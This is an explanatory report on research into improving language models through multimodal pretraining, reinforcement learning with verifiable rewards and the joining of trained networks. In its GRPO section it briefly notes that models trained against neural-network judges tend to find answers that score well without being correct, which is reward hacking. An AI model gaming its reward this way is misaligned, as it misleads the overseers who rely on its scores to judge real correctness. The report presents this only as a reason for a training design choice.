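The padding model is a good control for finding out what images contribute, but a developer who left out images would not replace them with blank tokens. The developer could spend the money on more text instead. An earlier paper from the same group, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), allows a comparison with this alternative. The group trained models on 250 billion tokens of text plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens.

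Adding multimodal data did no visible harm when the amount of text was held fixed. At 3 billion active parameters, the text-only model averaged 44.8% over 16 text benchmarks, and the models with multimodal data averaged between 45.2% and 46.0%. On one of these benchmarks, SpatialEval, which tests reasoning about mazes and maps described only in words, the model with the most multimodal data scored 41.4% and the text-only model 36.0%. The difference was marginal in the two smallest models and grew in the larger ones. However, the model with the most multimodal data had also used 30% more compute.

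To account for this, Wu and colleagues fitted curves of text loss against compute and estimated the total compute each mixture needed to match a text-only model. Adding one, two or three multimodal tokens for every ten text tokens raised the requirement by 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% respectively. For the last mixture, the compute-equivalent gain on text loss is therefore 1/1.169, or about 0.86, so a text-only model could match its text loss with 14% less compute.

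The multimodal data still had some value for text. With the richest mixture, matching the text-only model's loss took 0.899 times that model's compute on text, plus 0.270 times on multimodal data. The multimodal data therefore replaced 0.101 times the text-only compute, which makes it a little over a third as useful as text, per unit of compute, for reducing text loss. In the padding experiment, which used the same mixture, blanking out the images had almost no effect on text loss. If both sets of fits are right, nearly all of this value came from the words in the image-text data.

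The published scores also allow a comparison at equal compute. The researchers tested the models after every 25 billion tokens and kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) constant after an initial warm-up, so scores from partway through training are reasonably comparable. From 25 to 250 billion total tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model with the richest mixture had a lower general average than the text-only model at all ten tests, by about 0.8 points on average. On SpatialEval, it was about 2 points ahead on average but behind at four of the ten tests. With the same compute, then, images seem to have modestly improved performance on spatial questions and slightly reduced general text ability.

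Models trained on the multimodal data could also answer questions about images, an ability that no amount of text provides. This ability improved with size, and so did the benefit from worked examples in the prompt. Three examples made no difference to the smallest model's average score on image questions, but they raised the largest model's by 2.4 points.

The two papers evidently describe the same training run, because the 3-billion-parameter model with images has essentially identical scores in both on all 15 text benchmarks that they share. They are therefore not independent evidence about spatial reasoning. *More Than Seeing* adds a better control, which rules out captions as the cause of the spatial gain, but does not repeat the earlier experiment.

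### Video, captions and the effect on text

Tests at a different laboratory also found that multimodal training did little harm to text ability. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. Each model had about 1.5 billion active parameters. The multimodal models learned both to read images and to generate them by turning random noise into a picture step by step. The researchers measured text ability by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

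Training on text with video gave the lowest perplexity on web pages, slightly better than text alone, and training on text with captioned images gave the highest. A mixture of all the data, including video of robots with their movements written out as text, was only slightly worse than text alone. On a separate collection of notes, which resembled the training text less, every multimodal model did somewhat worse than the text-only one. The multimodal models trained on twice as many tokens, so these results show how adding images affects a model trained on a given amount of text, not that video is a better use of compute than more text.

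Captions add text that is very different from a typical web page, while raw video adds no text, so Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions caused the harm. They measured how far the average representation of a caption was from that of a web page. The distance was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for a stock-photo collection and 0.286 for captions written by another model. The two more distant sources also raised perplexity more, especially on the notes. Three sources are too few to establish the cause, but the padding experiment also supports this explanation. Its paired models were trained on the same captions, and they performed the same on ordinary text with or without the images.

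Tong and colleagues also compared models at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. Their model for text and images reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web pages, against 13.6 for a text-only model. With mixture-of-experts models, the text-only model had the lower perplexity, at 12.0 against 12.3. Both differences are small. Tong and colleagues do not say whether the budget covers both kinds of data or only the text, so these figures do not establish a compute-equivalent gain.

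*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested more systematically whether vision data helps language. The researchers kept the text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of images for the model to describe. The average score on 11 language benchmarks fell slightly, and perplexity rose a little. These researchers too attribute this to the wording of captions. When they instead added images for the model to generate, language scores fluctuated without a clear trend.

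The researchers then trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images of varying complexity. Compared with text alone, plain coloured backgrounds lowered perplexity by 0.211 and random noise lowered it by 0.183. Video raised it by 0.052 and photographs by 0.075. The researchers argue that the two kinds of data can help each other, but that complex images compete with text for the network's limited capacity, and with real photographs the competition outweighs the help.

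A plain red square improved perplexity more than any realistic image did, although it contains no knowledge about objects, space or cause and effect. The benefit must therefore come from some effect on how the network trains. Processing more tokens does not explain it alone, because a control model that processed the second kind of data without learning to predict it scored about the same as one trained on text alone. A slight improvement from video, like the one Tong and colleagues found, is thus weak evidence that the model learned something about the world from the video and applied it to text.

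The studies also got different results for video, which slightly helped text in one and slightly harmed it in the other. Tong and colleagues used one frame per second of raw video and ten times as much text, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used short instructional clips with eight frames each. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. So could chance, since a change of 0.052 is only 0.4% for models with a perplexity of about 13.

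### Why language helps vision more than vision helps language

Adding text helps with images more consistently than adding images helps with text. Tong and colleagues trained models on different combinations of text and images, with up to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text to a fixed number of image tokens consistently improved image generation. When they instead added images to a fixed number of text tokens, results improved slightly on web pages and declined slightly on the notes. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that more text also improved answers to questions about images, particularly questions that require knowledge of the world or involve reading charts and written words.

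Some of this asymmetry comes from the tests. Requests for images and questions about photographs are both written in words, so a model with better language has an advantage in both tasks. Tests about history or algebra don't depend on images in the same way. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, training on text also improved a model's ability to generate images without a written prompt.

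One comparison by Tong and colleagues is particularly relevant to growth without scale because it kept the number of training tokens fixed. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. Others received only 20 billion of these tokens, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. After the same final round of training on image questions, all the mixed models scored higher than the specialized one. Varied data therefore improved the models' ability to answer questions about images more than the same amount of training on that task alone.

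The same was true when a model had to predict what a robot's camera would show after a movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of robot navigation data helped more than adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data. In another test, with the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance was competitive when only 1% of the data came from robot navigation. The model seems to have learned most of what it needed from general video and images, and then only had to learn how movements change the camera's view.

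Even within one network, knowledge does not automatically transfer from one task to another. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one concept, such as "yellow", from the drawing examples but kept it in the examples that involved describing scenes or answering questions about them. The model then drew yellow objects no better than a model that had never encountered the concept. Knowledge of shapes also failed to transfer. Knowledge of spatial relations, size and number did transfer from describing to drawing, but hardly at all in the other direction, apart from a little help with counting.

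In some cases where transfer failed, models that had previously drawn a colour or shape still learned to answer questions about it faster once the researchers put it back into the questions. Their average accuracy during this later training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of models with no previous exposure. Images may therefore give a model knowledge that does not show up on a text benchmark until the model has practised applying it to text. The experiment did not test this, since it only covered transfer between tasks that involve images.

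Images also need more data than text as models grow. For networks that use all their parameters for every token, Tong and colleagues estimated how the best number of parameters N and tokens D grows with compute C:

- Text: N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53
- Images: N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

Eliminating compute (C) gives the optimal amount of training data (D) as a function of parameter count (N), with D ∝ N^1.13 for text and D ∝ N^1.70 for images. The ratio of optimal image data to optimal text data therefore grows as about N^0.57. It would be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. A developer of a very large model would have to train it on too little image data or far more text than necessary.

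Mixture-of-experts models reduced this conflict. Their exponents were 0.41 and 0.59 for text and 0.36 and 0.64 for images. The ratio therefore grows only as about N^0.34, or tenfold between 1 billion and 1 trillion active parameters. The network can use different blocks for each kind of data. After training, most of the blocks mainly processed text.

These projections extend far beyond the models trained for them, and the exponents differ between studies. For text in mixture-of-experts models, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* found that the best number of parameters grows roughly as C^0.65, much faster than the C^0.41 that Tong and colleagues found. A second way of analysing the same kind of training runs in *More Than Seeing* gave C^0.58. Images plausibly need more data than text, but a specific figure for a trillion-parameter model is not reliable.

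### Whether larger models would benefit more

One objection to all these experiments is that the models are small. The largest in the padding experiment took about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the compute for Chinchilla and about 1/85,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* scales up to mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion total parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and reports that its main findings held. These models are still modest by current standards. Images may help a model with text only once it is large enough to connect what it learns from the two.

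The spatial advantage was greatest in the largest model of the padding experiment, and the advantage on mazes and maps grew with size in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. These results give some support to the idea that larger models would gain more, but the trend is uneven. In the padding experiment, the second-smallest model had an advantage of 3.6 points, the next size up had none, and the next two had about 1.2. The evidence for growth comes largely from the 3-billion-parameter pair, where the advantage varied between −0.2 and 4.4 points during training. Both papers rely on the same run for the largest model with images, so a lucky run would affect both.

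The change during training is slightly better evidence. For the largest pair, the spatial advantage averaged 1.5 points over the first four tests and 3.0 over the last four, when the models had trained on much more text. If the models were quickly learning from text everything they could learn about space from images, the advantage should have shrunk. But they trained on only 250 billion tokens of ordinary text, less than a fifth of what Chinchilla trained on. The linear theory in *Better Together* still predicts that images would help less with far more text.

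General text ability showed no comparable trend that could be extended to larger models. The difference in text loss stayed close to zero at every size, and the average benchmark score was higher with images at some sizes and with padding at others. Larger models might behave differently, but these curves give no reason to expect that images would make them better at mathematics or programming. A more decisive test would train several pairs of larger models from different random starting points and give the text-only models enough additional text to use the same compute.

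## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Adding images to pretraining hardly changed what language models could do with text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a far larger effect and can multiply a model's score on hard mathematics problems without adding parameters. Researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

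### How one training step works

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models. GRPO is a version of the method described in the theory section, and it makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely. In each training step in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. An attempt earned a reward if its answer was correct or its code passed the test cases, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags.

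GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation, which gives each attempt i an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7, but if only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9.

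GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. It divides each attempt's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and gives no further credit for pushing this ratio beyond a chosen limit. A small penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without setting a maximum distance from the original model.

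Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the answers, whereas people's preferences about chatbot text are subjective. DeepSeek chose not to use neural networks to judge the reasoning, because in long training runs a model tends to find answers that score well without being correct.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

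DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 questions. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero, published it in January 2025 and described it again in *Nature* that September.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students with 30 problems that year. The base model solved 15.6% of the problems in a single attempt, and R1-Zero solved 77.9%. When R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem and submitted the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which summarizes the January version, gives 71.0% for a single attempt.)

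R1-Zero is a clear case of capability growing with a fixed number of parameters. Reinforcement learning did add to its training compute, but probably by a small fraction. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the model would have written about 210 billion tokens, while pretraining a model of this kind takes trillions. Compute per answer rose much more, which makes the trained model more expensive to run. During training, its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

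R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek first trained it to imitate thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more imitation. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for staying in one language, which made performance slightly worse. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems, hardly more than R1-Zero, so most of its mathematical ability evidently did not depend on the added examples.

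### Training a small model or copying a large one

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve much smaller models by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples it had selected with R1's help.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well without a larger teacher by running large-scale reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the model of the same size distilled from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond present limits may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

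This comparison weakens the claim that reinforcement learning can replace size. The two small models had the same number of parameters and needed about the same compute per token, but the better one depended on a teacher with 21 times as many parameters. Reinforcement learning with broadly the same method also brought the large base model to 77.9% but the small one only to 47.0%. This suggests the base model matters a great deal, though the two base models differed in training data as well as size.

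### What base models can do with many attempts

The main evidence that reinforcement learning does not give a model new abilities comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training gave a model new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve even with many attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. Two other trained models started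 almost 30% ahead but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Base models also overtook the trained models in programming and on questions about images.

One objection is that a model given many attempts could guess the right answer without solving the problem. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results make luck an unlikely explanation, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

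The study also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, which performed about equally well. None brought the trained model's single-attempt score close to what the base model could reach with 256 attempts. Distillation, by contrast, often let a model solve problems that its base version could not. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RLVR methods of the time made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, and that trained models did worse at large k because they concentrated on some of these solutions and produced others less often.

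In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked 29 GSM8K problems that a base model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they let the base model sample 64 answers to each problem, it solved all 29, and on average almost a quarter of its first attempts were correct. The training clearly did not create the ability to solve these problems. However, the problems were easy by current standards, and a model that succeeds in one attempt out of four can easily find solutions to learn from. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems near the limit of what a model can do.

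In a related experiment, Du and colleagues found that much of an early gain can come from formatting. They scored answers both with and without requiring the correct tags. Short training greatly improved the score that required tags but had much less effect on the one that ignored them. They then identified the internal signals that training had strengthened, mostly related to layout and the start of new steps, and amplified them in the untrained model. Its score with tags required rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But after 2,000 more training steps, accuracy ignoring tags also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting cannot explain. Formatting is also a poor explanation for R1-Zero's gain, because for that to be true, the base model would already have had to solve most AIME problems in a single attempt.

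A third result, from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single training run and 30 problems. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 score of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 solved problems to 19. The ten problems that the original model never solved remained unsolved. Verma calls the result decisive for his own set-up but not in general, and because of it he cancelled a longer run that might have tested the point further.

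The run also seems to have damaged the model. Elsewhere in the book, Verma reports that the same kind of training, which changed all of the model's weights, cut its AIME accuracy in long-reasoning mode from 45.8% to 22.2%. A version that trained only a small set of added weights scored 46.7%. The model may have lost the problem at pass@64 because updating all the weights harmed it, or by chance, so the loss is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities.

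### Cases where the trained model solved more

Reinforcement learning may add more when a model has to act as well as reason. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions compare two things that the model can look up separately, while others need two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. The model could search up to five times per attempt.

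With one attempt, the original and trained models did about equally well on the sequential questions. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original solved 77. The gap widened as attempts increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On mathematics problems without the search tool, both models solved 84 of 100.

The trained model solved five problems that the original did not, and the original solved one that the trained model did not, which gives the difference of four. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics test, each model solved three problems that the other did not, which shows how much results vary from one set of attempts to another. The comparison questions also split five to one, although Zhai and colleagues describe the expansion as specific to sequential questions. Together,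 the two kinds of question split ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that training helped with searching, but there is almost no evidence that it helped more with sequential searches.

The clearest contrast was with a model trained to imitate expert search records for the same 200 training questions. It solved 73 of the sequential questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation-trained model missed, and failed on one that it solved. The searches suggested that reinforcement learning had changed how the model used the information it found more than what it looked for.

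*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, is a larger example of a search agent. Its developers trained an existing open model, GLM 4.5 Air, on two kinds of search task: identifying an entity from several clues and writing a report from medical abstracts. The model also improved on four kinds of task absent from the training, including calculations from company accounts. With ten parallel attempts combined into one answer, the system matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the developers' own tests, though this used extra compute at the time of answering. The developers regard the improvement as more than a sharpening of the original model. The transfer to new tasks suggests that the model learned general search habits, but transfer alone does not show that the original model would have failed with enough attempts.

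The timing of reinforcement learning may also matter. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to them. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised the score with 32 attempts.

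When the model first learned to imitate one written solution for each problem, reinforcement learning still raised its single-attempt score but lowered its score with 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues conclude that imitation before reinforcement learning, rather than reinforcement learning itself, causes the narrowing that other studies report. Imitation also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Some runs on very early copies of the model failed to improve it, and the published gains for those copies come from the runs that succeeded.

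Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for gains on problems beyond a model's reach. They sorted training problems by how many attempts the model needed, up to 256. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, half just within the smaller model's reach and half just outside it. The smaller model studied these solutions before reinforcement learning on problems in a selected range of difficulty. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds, remeasuring difficulty before each.

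Reinforcement learning combined with help from a teacher raised the average pass@256 score on competition mathematics by 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. With 256 attempts per problem, a gain this large is hard to explain by better reliability alone. But because the method also relied on a teacher, the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The method used far fewer written solutions than the 800,000 in DeepSeek's distillation, so a little outside help may be enough to make hard problems learnable, after which reinforcement learning can build on the first successes.

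### Which choices the training changes

The gains come with few changes to what a model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Training had raised the single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed.

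This affected only about 4% of tokens, yet it raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The base model produced the other 96%, so it could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was steered at the right moments. The few replacements had large effects because every later token depends on those before it. The average answer grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's.

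The trained model almost always began with "Alright". Forcing only this opening word on the base model raised its score to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain from training. Presumably the word led the base model into a style it had already learned and that goes with careful working. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. The trained model also used words such as "Wait" often, but inserting them by fixed rules did not have the same benefit, because the model has to reconsider at the right points and a fixed rule cannot identify them.

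Making the base model more decisive was not enough either. One test favoured whole answers to which the base model already gave a high probability, which helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Another used the base model's most likely token at each point of disagreement and scored 14.7%. Training had therefore changed which option the model ranked highest at some important points, as well as how strongly it favoured its top choices.

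Verma found a similar concentration in Qwen3-14B. In 2,048 tokens of mathematical working, 5% of the tokens accounted for half of the total change in token probabilities (measured on a logarithmic scale). These were mostly tokens where the original model had been uncertain. Some of this is expected, since a token that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely.

The same few choices can help a model find facts it has already stored. A model asked which procedure a medical billing code refers to may answer at once and get it wrong, or it may first recall the chapter and range of codes and then narrow down the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1 on such questions. R1 led by 23.7 points when both models had to answer directly. Its lead shrank to 7.5 points when the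 models were prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes, so V3 must have already stored much of the knowledge it failed to recall when answering directly.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on obscure facts and tested it on common facts of other kinds, all of which it had previously failed to recall. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 0% to 10.1%, while imitating the correct answers to the same training questions raised it to only 1.0%. Practice on fresh attempts made the difference. When the model repeatedly generated answers, kept the correct ones and trained on them, it reached 9.6%, compared with 2.4% when it did this only once. Since the training contained none of the tested facts, the model must have learned a better way to retrieve facts it had already stored.

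Distilled models often did worse than reasoning models at this kind of recall, and some did worse than the models they started from. The distilled models wrote self-correcting phrases but tended to keep their original wrong guesses. Distillation therefore isn't always the better choice, even though it did better in DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies in the table differ in several respects at once. The last column gives the effect of training at the stated number of attempts.

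| Experiment | Training before reinforcement learning | Task | Attempts | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | Pretraining only | Minerva mathematics | 128 | About 9% fewer |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Pretraining only | AIME mathematics | 16 | From 30% to 40% |
| Bansal and colleagues, direct | Pretraining only | School mathematics | 32 | More |
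| Bansal and colleagues, after imitation | Pretraining and written solutions | School mathematics | 32 | Fewer |
| Zhai and colleagues | Pretraining and instruction tuning | Sequential search | 64 | From 77% to 81% |
| Cai and colleagues | Varies, with teacher solutions added | Competition mathematics | 256 | 9.8 points more |

The studies disagree partly because they used different numbers of attempts. A trained model can be ahead with 16 or 32 attempts and behind with 128, so results with fewer attempts do not contradict those of Yue and colleagues. The gain that Bansal and colleagues found at 32 attempts might shrink or reverse with several hundred.

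Earlier fine-tuning also matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning started from base models without any imitation stage, and the range of problems they could solve still narrowed. Those models were much stronger than the partly trained one in the pretraining experiment. At large k, a strong base model may already solve nearly every benchmark problem it has a realistic chance of solving, which leaves little room for improvement. A model that solves 2% of school mathematics problems in one attempt has far more room to improve.

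The effect of imitation depends on the quality of the examples. In the 1-billion-parameter model, imitation with only one written solution per problem gave lower single-attempt scores than reinforcement learning, but imitation with about 23 solutions per problem beat reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts. Many different solutions seem to widen the range of methods a model can use, while a few may limit it to one method. This would help explain why imitation of 800,000 examples worked so well for DeepSeek and imitation of 200 search records did harm.

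The results also depend on the base model's knowledge of the subject. Bansal and colleagues got weaker gains from their original model on harder mathematics problems, so they tried two changes. First, they used a model with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text. It scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. Second, they kept the model at 1 billion parameters and added 10 billion tokens of training text rich in mathematics and reasoning. This produced a substantially larger gain, although the bigger model had used about 3.3 times as much pretraining compute. Scores before reinforcement learning also predicted scores after it. Better preparation can therefore increase the gain from reinforcement learning without a larger network, at least at this small scale.

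Longer training might also extend a model's range, but there is little evidence for this. Du and colleagues found real gains in accuracy only after the early improvements in formatting, so a short run can miss them. But they did not test whether the original model could already solve the additional problems solved after the long run. Verma notes that others have claimed that much longer training on varied tasks extends a model's range, but he did not test this.

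Together, the results support the sceptical view, with qualifications. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics, starting from a capable base model, mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, and can eliminate some rare ones. The model seems to become able to solve a wider range of problems when it starts out weak or a teacher provides a few successes, and perhaps when it learns to use a tool. None of these experiments used a model nearly as large as today's largest.

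### Why reliability matters

Training may still have improved a model whose pass@k curve is flat at large k. One correct attempt among many is useful only when something can pick it out, as good tests may do for a program. A person who asks a medical or legal question usually receives one answer and cannot check 128 of them. For that person, a model that is right 80% of the time is far more capable than one that is right 10% of the time, even if both would eventually produce a correct answer.

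When a reliable checker exists, the fairest comparison accounts for answer length. In the experiment with 120 AIME problems, the trained model scored 19.3% and the base model scored 10.0% with a single attempt per problem. The trained model wrote about 6,500 tokens per answer, twice as many as the base model, so the base model could make two attempts with the same number of tokens. Two attempts would raise its score to 20.0% only if they never solved the same problem, so the real figure would be lower. Training thus helped the model use each token better as well as making its answers longer, but the advantage is smaller than the single-attempt scores suggest.

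Reliability also determines how long a task a model can finish. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 90% raised the chance of solving the whole problem from about 0.1% to 35%. A test of single steps would show no new ability at large k, because even the original model is practically certain to get a step right at least once in 64 attempts. But in 64 attempts at the whole problem, the original model has only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, while the trained model is almost certain to succeed. Whether the improvement counts as sharpening or as a new ability therefore depends on whether the test covers a single step or the whole problem.

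## Experiments on joining and merging trained networks

Reinforcement learning improves one model by training it further. The third route combines several trained models into one, either by connecting their layers or by merging their weights. This can take little compute, and the combined model can have abilities that none of its parts had. But most of its knowledge comes from those parts, which often needed very large training runs.

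### Stitching two networks together

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To stitch two networks together, researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the other's late layers through a small map, usually a linear one. They freeze both networks and train only the map.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) joined parts of separately trained image classifiers. It replaced the early layers of AlexNet, which names the object in a photograph, with those of other networks. AlexNet's first guess is normally wrong 43% of the time. Without a trained map between the two parts, the error was above 99%, because the units of separately trained networks do not line up, which also prevents averaging their weights. With a map, replacing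 the first layer did not increase the error. Replacing the first five layers raised it to 50% if the new layers came from a network trained on the same photographs, and to 65% if they came from one trained to recognize places. Early layers evidently detect features that are useful for most images, while later ones are more specialized.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured success by a stitching penalty:

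penalty = loss of the stitched network with the best map − loss of the second network alone

Stitching together two networks that differed only in their random starting points raised the error by no more than about 3 percentage points, whichever layer was used. Stitching networks trained without labels to one trained with them raised it by no more than 5 points. Using the early layers of an untrained network raised the error much more, so the map joining the networks was too simple to make up for untrained layers.

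The penalty can also be negative. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when it received early layers from one trained on 25,000. The donor had learned from more data, however, and the researchers compared the result with the weaker network, not with the donor. Stitching therefore shows that two networks have compatible representations, but gives no evidence that they can do more together than the better one can alone.

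High accuracy in a joined network may not show that the two original networks have compatible representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small networks could reach high accuracy when the output of a late layer went into a much earlier position in the other network, where the receiving layers would normally get quite different input. The researchers suspect that the map between the networks produces a different representation that happens to give similar results, rather than reproducing the usual one.

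### Connecting images to a finished language model

Joining adds a clear new ability when the two networks handle different kinds of input. DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) was an early example. It connects a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model through two trained parts. The first condenses any number of image features into 64 visual tokens. The second is a set of cross-attention layers inserted into the language model, which give each text position a mixture of the visual tokens, weighted by their relevance to that position.

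A gate keeps the new layers from disrupting the language model. It multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α) before adding it to the existing representation, where α is a trained number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the joined model at first behaves exactly like the original, and visual information enters gradually as training changes α. The largest Flamingo has 80 billion parameters and contains the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. With 32 worked examples in its prompt, it outperformed the best systems trained specifically for the task on 6 of 16 image and video tasks.

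*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Salesforce, has a much smaller connector, a network of 188 million parameters that uses 32 learned queries to extract information from a frozen image encoder. In the first stage of training, the connector learned to match images with their captions and to write captions. In the second, an added layer converted the connector's output into the format of word representations, and the researchers placed the result before the text fed to a frozen language model.

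The table gives scores on two sets of questions about images, for models that were not trained on either set. Answering OK-VQA questions requires outside knowledge as well as the picture.

| System | Total parameters | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, smallest | 3.2 billion | 49.2% | 41.2% |
| Flamingo, largest | 80 billion | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 7.8 billion | 52.6% | 36.4% |
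| BLIP-2 with small FlanT5 | 4.1 billion | 63.0% | 40.7% |
| BLIP-2 with large FlanT5 | 12.1 billion | 65.0% | 45.9% |

Li and colleagues emphasize that BLIP-2 beat the largest Flamingo on VQAv2 with 54 times fewer trained parameters, but it was only 6.6 times smaller in total parameters. The trained-parameter count covers only what was trained to join the models and leaves out the frozen models that also help answer the question. BLIP-2's connector was about the same size in all three versions, yet changing the frozen language model from OPT to the small FlanT5 raised the VQAv2 score by more than 10 points.

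On OK-VQA, the largest Flamingo still scored higher than BLIP-2. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because its 70-billion-parameter language model contained more knowledge than BLIP-2's 11-billion-parameter one. If so, a better connector cannot supply knowledge that the language model lacks. But the two systems also differed in their training data and connectors, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

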